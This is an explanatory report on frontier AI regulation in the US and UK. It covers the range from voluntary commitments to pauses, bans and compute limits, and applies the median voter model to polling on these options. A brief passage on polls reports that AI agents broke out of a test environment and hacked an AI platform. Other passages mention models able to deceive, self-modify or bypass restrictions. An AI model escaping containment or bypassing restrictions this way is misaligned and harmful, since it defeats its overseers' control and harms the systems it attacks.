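# How voters and parties take positions on frontier AI regulation, a pause and limits on computing power

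## The policies in dispute, from voluntary rules to a ban

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Until recently it hardly figured in elections. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called AI policy a nonfactor in the 2024 presidential race and predicted that it would be the most important issue in 2028. By the autumn of 2026 lawmakers in Washington and London had introduced bills to outlaw some AI systems, and President Donald Trump had signed an agreement on safety with the heads of six technology companies. Parties and candidates now have to take positions. A long-standing theory of elections predicts that parties that want to win will move towards the voter in the middle. To see where the middle might be on AI, one first needs to know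 the options, which are easy to mix up because politicians use words like "pause", "ban" and "limits" loosely.

Nearly every proposal also refers to training, the stage at which an AI model learns from data, and to compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run models. Lawmakers usually measure compute as the total number of arithmetic operations in a model's training. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations.

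Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean, roughly, AI that would exceed human ability across most tasks. Bills define it in different ways, and the Trump administration has made its meaning less clear still. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" wherever it used to write "Artificial Intelligence", as IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported. A week earlier, he had complained that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A federal document about "Super Intelligence" may therefore concern an ordinary chatbot. This report uses the word in its older, narrower sense.

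### Rules that let development continue

The least restrictive option is to have no AI-specific rules. Developers would still be subject to general laws on fraud, hacking or defective products, but would decide for themselves what to build and when to release it. US federal policy has stayed close to this. McGuire described it as "near-zero" regulation and pointed out that when leading laboratories held back their most advanced models for fear of misuse, no law required them to. Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

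Voluntary commitments come next. In June 2026 Trump set up a process through which developers may share frontier models with the government before releasing them, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* noted. The larger step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, a one-page document that Trump signed with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Each company committed itself to four layers of control:

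- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, including on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties or means of enforcement, and it doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out. Still, the accord is closer to regulation than the word "voluntary" suggests. Its signatories agreed that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A legislator could turn the four layers into a fairly ordinary safety law by copying them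 into a statute and adding fines.

Mandatory standards are laws that impose binding safety and security duties while letting development continue. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which followed in December 2025, has similar aims. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks and protect the models from theft. The US has only drafts at the federal level. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* includes a title on frontier AI that defines "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "independent verification organization", which are the usual parts of such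 a law.

Mandatory standards vary widely in strictness. A duty to publish a safety plan is a small burden on a developer, but a duty to obtain government approval before release, as makers of medicines must, could keep a finished model off the market for months. Both count as mandatory standards because a company that complies with either may continue its work. Two politicians who both "support regulation" can therefore want very different rules.

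### A pause and a permanent ban

A pause is a temporary halt to the development of more capable AI. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when more than 1,000 technologists, scientists and executives signed an open letter that called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Most later proposals would instead halt work until a condition is met, such as the adoption of safety rules. Some company leaders accept a pause on a different kind of condition. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that he would support one if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, quoted the remark in the findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence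 Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

A permanent ban has no exit condition, so only a new law could lift it. A ban and a pause can be hard to tell apart. The same findings quote a call by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, for a "prohibition" on superintelligence that would last until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. That prohibition is structured like a pause, though possibly a very long one.

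In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which includes both a pause and a ban. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

The pause would begin at once and apply to advanced AI systems, defined as those whose training took 10^25 operations or more. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. A strict form of mandatory standards would then replace the pause. Companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).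 They would also have to submit plans before development and win approval before release.

The ban would be permanent and would cover any system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, so a system only as good as people would also have been illegal. People who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate.

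Readers of the bill disagree about how much of today's AI it would outlaw. Besides superintelligence, it forbids systems that show any one of six "precursor" traits. These include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, bases its critique on the sponsors' own press release, in which they wrote that current models can already automate research to build smarter AI and can bypass restrictions to hack into computers. If so, current models have at least two of the forbidden traits. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, and *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, in Tom's Guide, interprets it as leaving many existing chatbots alone.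 That seems right for small or older models, but Reason's reading is hard to refute for the leading ones. Much would depend on how regulators and courts understood "automate".

In November 2026 Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI in repeated rounds. He thought some Republicans might support it. The larger bill is in committee in both chambers, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. It was unlikely from the start to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It will lapse if it doesn't pass before that Congress ends in January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

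In Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, which he defines as an AI system that could seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom. The definition makes no comparison with human ability, so a narrow system that was very good at attacking power grids might meet it. The bill would give the government powers to monitor and restrict precursors to superintelligence, and it calls on Britain to lead an international coalition for a worldwide prohibition. It is a Private Member's Bill without government backing, a type that rarely becomes law and that MPs often use to press ministers. The Commons scheduled its second reading, the first full debate, for 13 November 2026, and the legal commentary site Mondaq expected it to get little further.

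### Three limits on compute

Politicians and journalists use "limits on compute" for any of three different policies. The mildest is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on legal duties. As enacted, SB 53 and the RAISE Act both set it at 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". In the US Senate, S. 2938 would also use 10^26 to define advanced AI, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket. A company may exceed a threshold, even a hundredfold, provided that it meets the duties.

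A compute cap is an amount of computing power that no one may exceed. Among current US bills, the Sanders and Casar bill comes closest to setting one, with a line at 10^25 that Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, described as a hard ceiling. The line would be a ceiling only during the pause. Once the new department was operating, it would become a threshold that determines which developers need a charter and approval. EU rules already use 10^25 as a threshold. The number alone is therefore a poor guide to how strict a policy is.

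A data centre moratorium is a temporary stop to building or permitting data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. Sanders introduced the main federal example, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, on 25 March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York presented it with him. The bill would halt the construction and upgrading of any site used to develop or run AI models at scale. It would also cover sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense server racks or liquid cooling typical of AI work, whatever their use. It would ban exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws, presumably to keep construction from moving abroad. The bill went to committee on the day Sanders introduced it, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50 (2026), and it too will lapse in January unless it passes.

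Such a moratorium limits compute only indirectly. The compute used in a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the length of the run. A moratorium holds down the number of chips and, by blocking upgrades, slows improvement in their speed, but it doesn't limit the length of a run or shut down existing sites. A finished 20-megawatt data centre with 14,000 modern chips, each managing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would pass 10^25 operations in about three weeks. A company could also shift chips from serving customers to training, or find methods that get more out of each operation. A moratorium might not stop any training runs in the short term, but over several years it would probably slow frontier AI a good deal, since developers have relied on ever larger sites.

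Its appeal also extends well beyond concern about AI risk. The moratorium would end only when Congress had passed laws that meet a long list of conditions and had expressly lifted it. One condition is federal review of AI products before release, partly to protect "the future of humanity". The others concern jobs, the sharing of AI companies' wealth, electricity bills, the climate, public subsidies, union labour and the right of communities to refuse a site. Mollenkamp reported in *Data center moratorium pitched as counter to AI impacts* that, when the sponsors presented the bill, Sanders said it would allow time to understand AI's risks, while Ocasio-Cortez talked about energy costs. At local level, concerns like Ocasio-Cortez's seem to dominate. Landes attributed the data centre measures on local ballots in November 2026 mainly to worries about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.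 A vote for a moratorium is therefore weak evidence that the voter wants a pause in AI development.

### Preemption

Americans also disagree about which level of government should regulate AI. Preemption means a federal law that prevents states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. It has mattered a great deal because Congress has done so little, while state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025, by McGuire's count. That year the House passed a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation as part of Trump's budget bill. Senate Republicans tried to keep a version that made federal broadband money depend on compliance, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it.

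That margin overstates how far senators agreed. Ted Cruz, who had championed the freeze, voted to remove it after a compromise fell apart, and others objected to overriding state laws without a federal standard to replace them. A House bill revived the idea in September 2025 and would establish "a temporary moratorium preempting certain State laws", according to Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025). In March 2026 the White House published a policy framework that centred on preemption and added some protections for children.

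Federal preemption of state AI laws can loosen or tighten regulation, depending on what replaces them. If Congress overrode California's SB 53 without replacing it, the state would move back towards having no AI-specific rules. A federal law that preempted state laws but imposed stricter duties than California's would increase regulation in the country as a whole.

### The scale

The options run from least to most restrictive as follows:

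1. No AI-specific rules: general law applies, and developers decide the rest.
2. Voluntary commitments: developers make promises, such as those in the White House accord, and face no legal penalty for breaking them.
3. Mandatory standards: developers have binding duties, which may go as far as government approval before release, and development continues.
4. A pause: the development of more capable AI stops until a stated condition is met.
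5. A permanent ban on superintelligence: nobody may ever build it, unless legislators repeal the law.

A politician who supports several of these policies, as Sanders and Casar do, is placed on the scale according to the most restrictive one. Compute thresholds are at 3, a temporary compute cap is at 4, and a permanent cap would be near 5. Data centre moratoria and preemption are not on the scale, for the reasons above.

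The order of the last two policies is debatable. A pause would stop work that companies are doing now, while a ban only on superintelligence might not affect today's products for years, so someone could reasonably want the ban and oppose the pause. The ban comes last here because it has no end date and because the main American version also covers systems well short of superintelligence. The numbers show only the order of the policies, and the step from 3 to 4, where development stops, may well be larger than all the others combined.

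## The median voter model, and a survey that tests it on AI

The median voter theorem uses only the order of the options, not the distances between them. The Scottish economist Duncan Black published it in 1948, in a paper on committees that vote on motions, but he also had elections in mind. *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces a passage in which he says that a committee's members may sit in one room or be scattered across the country like the electors of a constituency, and that they may be choosing between candidates.

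### Black's theorem

The theorem assumes that voters have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each voter likes one option best, their ideal point, and likes the options on either side of it less the further away they are. Someone whose ideal point is mandatory standards must prefer voluntary commitments to no rules, and a pause to a permanent ban. The assumption doesn't determine whether that person prefers voluntary commitments or a pause, because the two lie on opposite sides of the ideal point. Two voters with the same ideal point may disagree about that, as Miller (2014) pointed out in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*.

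Some rankings break the pattern. A voter might like a pause best, no rules second and standards least, on the grounds that standards give false comfort and shield the largest companies from competitors. That is a coherent view, but with enough such voters a majority can go round in circles. Take three people:

- Ann ranks no rules first, standards second and a pause last.
- Ben ranks standards first, a pause second and no rules last.
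- Cara ranks a pause first, no rules second and standards last.

Two of the three voters prefer no rules to standards, two prefer standards to a pause, and two prefer a pause to no rules. Whichever option they adopt, two of them would prefer another.

Black proved that such a cycle can't arise when everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line. If the number of voters is odd, the median voter is the one in the middle when they line up by ideal point. That voter's ideal point beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, which makes it a Condorcet winner. There can be at most one Condorcet winner, as Vlek notes in *Duncan Black*, because two would each have to beat the other.

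The proof starts with a vote between the median voter's ideal point, *m*, and any laxer option. Voters whose ideal point is *m* prefer it by definition. Voters with stricter ideal points also prefer *m*, because it lies between their ideal point and the laxer option. With *n* voters, these voters number at least (*n* + 1)/2, which is a majority. If the rival option is stricter than *m*, the same argument works with the voters on the lax side, so *m* can't lose.

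When the number of voters is even, two of them are in the middle. If their ideal points differ, the options between those points tie with one another in a majority vote, and no other option beats them. In an electorate of millions, the two points are usually too close together for this to matter.

The proof shows where a majority could settle, but whether it settles there depends on the rules of debate. Aldrich (2023) explained that a committee will reach the median voter's favourite option if any member can propose anything at any time and members vote on two options at once. Someone, if only the median voter, will eventually propose that option, and it will then defeat every rival. Voters in a general election can't propose anything. They choose from what the parties offer, so the result depends on what the parties want.

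### Two parties on a line

The idea of placing competitors on a line came from economics. In *Stability in Competition*, Hotelling (1929) considered two shops on a street whose customers weigh price against distance. A shop free to choose its site will set up close beside its rival, on the side with more customers. Hotelling thought American parties did the same. The Democrats, once opposed to protective tariffs, had moved almost to the Republican position. They had little to fear from committed free-traders, who still preferred them to the Republicans, and they gained money and votes from people in between.

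Downs (1957) built this into a theory of elections in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*. In his model, a party is a team of people who want the income, prestige and power of office and choose policies only to win votes. If most voters cluster around the centre of a scale from 0 to 100, parties that start at 25 and 75 will both move to 50.

For example, suppose seven voters sit at 3, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 10 on a scale where 0 means no AI-specific rules and 10 means the strictest possible policy. Each votes for the nearer party.

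| First party | Second party | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 4 to 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 to 5 |
| 6 | 7 | 4 to 3 |
| 6 | 6 | tie |

The halfway point between the parties starts at 6.5. The voters at 3, 5, 6 and 6 are on the first party's side of it, so the first party wins. When the second party softens its position to 7, the halfway point falls to 5.5. The second party keeps its three strict voters, who are still closer to it than to the first party, and gains both voters at 6. The first party can respond by moving to 6. The second party then has to move to 6 too, because it would lose at any other position. It would get three votes at 7 and only two at 5.

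Both parties end at 6, the median, although the middle of the scale is 5, so convergence needn't produce a policy that looks moderate. If a serious AI accident moved every voter two points towards strictness, as far as the scale allows, their ideal points would be 5, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10 and 10. The median would be 8, and competition would move both parties to that stricter position. The strictest voter has little influence on the outcome. In the original example, that person could move from 10 to 7 and the parties would still meet at 6.

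Downs didn't think that two parties always meet. Voters at the extremes may stay at home once the parties become too alike, and in an electorate with two opposed camps a party can lose more votes at its own end than it gains in the centre. Put seven voters at 1, 1, 2, 5, 8, 9 and 9, and suppose that none of them will vote for a party more than 3 points away. The median is 5, but parties at 4 and 6 have no reason to close the gap. If the first party moved to 5, it would win over the middle voter, lose both voters at 1, and go down by 3 votes to 2. (It could do well by jumping past its rival to 7, but Downs ruled out such leaps, because voters would stop trusting a party that made one.)

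The prediction that two parties will meet at the median voter's ideal point therefore needs quite a few things to be true at once:

- The options lie on one line, and voters agree about their order.
- Voters have single-peaked preferences.
- Everyone votes, and votes for the party whose position on that line they prefer.
- There are only two parties, and the one with more votes wins.
- Parties care only about winning.
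- Parties know where the voters are.
- Parties can change position, and voters believe them when they do.

Several of these assumptions are doubtful for AI. AI policies may differ on more than one dimension, and many politicians care which policy results as well as who wins. A majority can have a consistent ranking even if some voters' preferences aren't single-peaked. The abstract of *Partial Single-Peakedness*, an article in *Public Choice*, describes simulations with three options by the political scientist R. G. Niemi (1969). The larger the share of voters with single-peaked preferences, the more likely the group's majority preferences were to form a consistent order.

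### Three options, two at a time

Finding a Condorcet winner on AI requires knowing how voters compare the options with one another, which most polls don't measure. A question about a pause alone measures how many people like the idea, but some of them may prefer standards.

The AI Policy Institute, a US think tank that favours government oversight of AI, did ask. On 10 and 11 June 2026 it put three policies to 1,007 likely voters, two at a time, and made them choose or answer that they were not sure. It published the results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and the wording of every question in *AI Toplines* (2026). The options were:

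- **No regulation.** AI systems face no regulatory requirements, and users bear all responsibility for illegal activity.
- **Mandatory standards**, which the questionnaire called "regulatory guardrails". Developers must implement safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models. The models must have safeguards against extreme risks, including the use of AI to make bioweapons and the possibility that AI evades human control.
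- **A ban.** Building systems more powerful than today's is illegal "for the time being", until research has proved that they would be safe.

The third option has an exit condition, so it is effectively a pause. The institute labels it an "outright ban" in its charts but acknowledges in the text that the measure is temporary. The survey didn't include a permanent ban on superintelligence as an option.

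| Pairing | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards v. no regulation | 78–8 | 82–7 | 77–9 | 74–8 |
| Standards v. temporary ban | 66–21 | 64–26 | 69–18 | 66–19 |
| Temporary ban v. no regulation | 63–17 | 73–11 | 56–24 | 60–17 |

Standards beat both alternatives, so they are the Condorcet winner. The temporary ban beats no regulation. This order is the same among Democrats, Republicans and independents, which is unusual for a question about regulating business. A Republican candidate who listened only to Republican voters would still choose standards, and would do better with a temporary ban than with no regulation.

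Between 13% and 19% of respondents were unsure in each pairing, too few to change any result. If all of them had sided with the losing option, standards would still have won in their two pairings by about 78 to 22 and 66 to 34, and the ban would have beaten no regulation by 63 to 36.

The sample is a more serious worry. The institute recruited through Cint Exchange, a marketplace for online panels whose members sign up to take surveys, so this was not a random sample of voters. It weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. It reports a margin of error of 4.2 points, but that figure doesn't account for any differences between people who join survey panels and people who don't. In its defence, the institute says that when it commissioned the pollster YouGov to repeat some of its questions in 2023,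 the answers were similar.

The institute also wrote the questionnaire, and a few of its choices probably raised support for regulation. According to its report, the central questions presented regulation with the counterargument attached, but the published wording of these three pairings contains no counterargument and doesn't mention slower innovation, cost or competition with China. The standards option names two frightening dangers and describes models that would have safeguards against them. If people saw the questions in the published order, they had just answered fifteen others about AI policy, one of which included the claim that there is "a serious risk of losing control of these systems".

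Where the institute did include the opponents' case, majorities still supported oversight. Support was 71% for mandatory safety tests before release, 65% for a formal review process and 59% for government testing for national security risks, with between 13 and 23% against. So friendly wording may explain part of the 70-point lead over no regulation, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it. The lead of standards over the ban is less certain, because describing the costs or weak enforcement of standards might have moved some voters to the ban and others to no regulation.

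### What supporters of standards want second

The three pairings also show people's second choices, assuming preferences are single-peaked along the line from no regulation through standards to the ban. Under that assumption nobody ranks standards last, so only four rankings are possible, and subtraction gives the size of the group holding each one.

The 8% who chose no regulation over standards must like no regulation best. The 21% who chose the ban over standards must like the ban best. In the pairing without standards, 17% chose no regulation. Eight points of that are the people who like it best, so the other 9 must be people whose first choice is standards. Likewise, 63% chose the ban, of whom 21 points like it best, and the remaining 42 must again be people who would rather have had standards. In points of the whole sample:

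- no regulation, then standards, then the ban: 8
- standards, then no regulation, then the ban: 9
- standards, then the ban, then no regulation: 42
- the ban, then standards, then no regulation: 21.

Among people whose first choice is standards and who have a clear second choice, more than four in five would therefore prefer a temporary halt to an unregulated industry. The same subtraction gives 47 points for a halt and 4 for an unregulated industry among Democrats, and 38 and 15 among Republicans.

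The four groups add up to 80%, and the rest are people who were unsure at some point. Some of them probably belong with the supporters of standards. In the survey, 78% chose standards over no regulation. Subtracting the 21% who like the ban best leaves 57% whose first choice is standards, but the list above has only 51%. The missing 6 points are presumably people who wanted standards but couldn't choose between a ban and no regulation, which would fit the higher share of unsure answers in that pairing.

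All of this is inferred from the totals for each question, and different sets of individual rankings can produce the same totals. *AI Crosstabs* (2026), the institute's breakdown of the results by group, shows that all 1,007 respondents answered all three questions. The institute could therefore count the actual rankings, but it has published only the totals.

Still, the totals limit how far off these estimates can be. Only 8% preferred no regulation to standards, so at most 8% can have ranked standards last and broken the single-peaked pattern. If they all did, the estimates of 42% and 9% could rise by up to 8 points between them, and neither could fall. Some limits hold even without assumptions about preferences or about the unsure. Since 66% chose standards over the ban and 63% chose the ban over no regulation, which adds up to 129%, at least 29% of respondents must have done both. No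 more than 17% can have preferred no regulation to the ban. In this sample, supporters of standards do lean towards strictness, though the exact size of the lean is uncertain.

Second choices show a party which mistake would lose it more votes. A party that proposes a pause beats a rival that proposes no regulation by 46 points, but loses by 45 to one that proposes standards. The popularity of a pause therefore depends heavily on what the other side offers, and a party that insists on having no rules lets its opponents propose very strict ones and still win.

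The median voter is well inside the group that most wants standards, since counting up from the lax end, 8% most want no regulation and about 57% most want standards. Miller showed that if voters always prefer the closer of two options, even when the two lie on opposite sides of their ideal point, one option beats another exactly when it is closer to the median. On that assumption, the second choices imply that the median voter is closer to a temporary ban than to no regulation.

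Voluntary commitments weren't among the three options, but a separate question compared required government review of advanced models before release with voluntary review. Respondents preferred required review by 65 to 22. If the model is right, the White House accord is too lax for the median voter and the Sanders and Casar bill is too strict, so a party at either position could gain votes by moving to mandatory standards.

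Mandatory standards range from mild to strict, however, and none of the institute's questions compared the two. A later poll suggests that the median voter is towards the strict end. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, offered respondents four speeds of development. According to the Egyptian news site El Balad, 30% wanted to pause the development of powerful AI systems until people can assess their safety, 47% wanted to slow it down for the same purpose, 14% wanted to keep the current pace and 5% wanted to speed it up. The pause group makes up only 30%, but the first two groups together make up 77%, so the median respondent wants to slow AI down. A review that can delay a release might do that, but a safety plan on a company's website would hardly have that effect.

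### The same test on local data centres

The June survey repeated the three-way design for data centres in the respondent's own community. Respondents preferred a ban on new data centres to data centres with no AI-specific rules by 57% to 21%. When the alternative to the ban was a data centre whose AI systems would be subject to safeguards, 47% chose the data centre and 38% chose the ban. The regulated data centre also beat the unregulated one by 73% to 6%, so it is the Condorcet winner.

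The institute announced this result in a press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), arguing that opposition depends less on the data centres themselves than on whether they come with rules. It describes the 47% as majority support, but 47% is not a majority, and the ban could have won if enough of the 15% who were unsure had backed it. The spatial model would also predict the 19-point fall, because a rival option that moves closer to the voters in the middle takes some of them away, whatever the subject. Support for the ban on more powerful AI fell much further in the same test, from 63% to 21%. That ban kept a third of its supporters when safeguards were on offer, while the ban on local data centres kept two thirds.

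Opposition to data centres therefore seems harder to shift than support for halting AI. A likely reason is that the safeguards on offer covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and help for displaced workers, but not the usual local complaints about electricity bills and noise.

The parties' supporters also differ more on this question. Republicans preferred the regulated data centre to a ban by 54% to 29%, while Democrats split evenly, at 44% each.

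The voting system could matter here as well. A primer from the University of Chicago gives an example with three candidates, Red, Purple and Blue. Purple would beat Red with 55% of the vote and Blue with 70%, but only 25% of voters like Purple best, so Red wins an ordinary election in which each person names one candidate. By the subtraction used above, 38% of respondents like a ban on data centres best, and between 34 and 41% like a regulated data centre best. The ban might well win a three-way contest on that issue, even though a majority of those with an opinion would rather have a data centre with safeguards than a ban. Standards for frontier AI don't have this weakness, because more than half of the sample appears to like them best.

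## What voters say about AI risk, a pause and data centres

Candidates and journalists mostly see polls about a single policy, and several of these appear to show that about two thirds of Americans want to halt AI development. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only about a fifth wanted a halt when mandatory standards were the alternative. Both results can be right, because people can support a halt when asked about it alone and still prefer mandatory standards.

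### Risk and speed

Worry about AI is widespread in the United States, but it has hardly changed since mid-2023. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, during the first months of ChatGPT. In June 2026, among 3,488 adults, it was again 52%, while 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% felt both equally.

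A month later, *Opposition to data centers growing* (Emerson College Polling, 2026) found that 63% of likely voters were concerned and 14% were excited. The higher level of concern probably reflects the polls' different middle answers rather than a sudden change of mood. Pew offered "equally", which suits the many people who have mixed feelings, whereas Emerson offered "neither", which 22% chose.

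Polls on the speed of AI development give fairly steady results. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, using a panel that NORC recruits at random. They found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right speed and 8% too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In February, 63% had answered "too quickly" in a Pew Research Center poll (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

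Between those two polls, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI cancelled a model release over safety concerns (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). The events of that summer don't seem to have caused a surge in concern, though the comparison is rough because 16% of Pew's respondents chose a "not sure" option.

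In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI that manages the risks and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, and 63% were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points from two years earlier. Fox News (2026) reported that in May 2026, 80% of another 1,002 registered voters put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation, and 77% thought federal regulation was extremely or very urgent. The margins are more impressive because both questions named something voters would give up, but few people like to say they are against care or the public interest.

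In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

When pollsters ask about catastrophe directly, majorities also express concern. A Quinnipiac University poll found in September 2026 that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, though Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said people worried much more about humans using AI to harm others. In October, 62% told Reuters/Ipsos that they feared AI could get out of control. The London firm Public First, which polled 2,064 American adults for Politico in mid-September, found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. That figure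 includes the 17% of all respondents who thought it almost certain, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Some of that 17% probably don't expect extinction and chose the strongest answer available to show how much they dislike where AI is going.

### Support for a pause or a ban

Data for Progress, a progressive American pollster, found some of the strongest support for halting AI. In September 2026 it asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar proposal, announced the week before. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans.

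The question combined a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so the 68% can't be divided between the two strictest positions on the scale. Some supporters may not want either policy for its own sake, and may back the bill mainly to get the mandatory standards that would replace the pause.

Polls on superintelligence alone give slightly lower figures, which have changed little in three years. In a September 2023 YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) also reports 63% support for a ban on smarter-than-human AI, based on a survey of 1,099 adults earlier in 2023 for the Sentience Institute, a US research organisation.

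The communications firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. Just under two thirds wanted an immediate pause until developers had shown advanced AI to be safe. In late September 2026, the firm asked 1,000 registered voters about companies building AI that is "smarter than humans at nearly everything", and 58% were opposed. Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reports that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over such AI.

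Support for a pause in AI development is about as high in five other countries as in the United States. Public First asked more than 2,000 adults in each of the six countries the same question between 13 and 15 September 2026. Respondents could say that AI is already good enough and development should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue because of the benefits. According to the Romanian broadcaster Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, support for the pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom, with the United States at 48% and Canada, France and Spain also within that range. Between 31% and 40% in each country wanted development to continue, according to the Ukrainian site Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

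Support for a pause is not noticeably lower in Germany, France and Spain, which already have mandatory standards under the EU's AI Act, than in the United States, which has no federal equivalent. This suggests that few respondents had existing rules in mind when they answered.

### Why the same idea can win two thirds or one fifth

Support for a halt falls as the alternative gets closer to what most people want:

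| Poll (2026) | Alternative to a halt | For a halt | For the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September | none named; support or oppose | 68% | 25% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Public First for Politico, September | continued development | 48% | 31% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | slower development | 30% | 47% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |

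The two AI Policy Institute rows are the best evidence that the alternative matters. The same people answered both questions, so differences in sample, date or sponsor can't explain the gap. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov poll in mid-September, fits the same pattern, since people wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Support for a pause in the Politico poll was lower than one might expect, given that the poll didn't offer mandatory standards as an alternative. This is partly because 22% answered "don't know". Among people who gave an opinion, 61% chose the pause, compared with 73% in the Data for Progress poll and 79% when the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between a pause and no regulation. Supporters of standards could also have chosen either side in the Politico poll, because "continue" doesn't rule out regulation and that option mentioned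 the benefits of AI.

Survey researchers also suspect that questions like the one Data for Progress asked overstate support because of acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever an interviewer proposes. If acquiescence were strong here, support for restrictions should shrink when people have to answer "no" to support them. In Bryson Gillette's September 2026 question on superintelligence, people had to oppose what companies were doing, and 58% did. That was 5 points below the 63% who had endorsed a ban or prevention in 2023. The samples and dates differ, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it doesn't look large.

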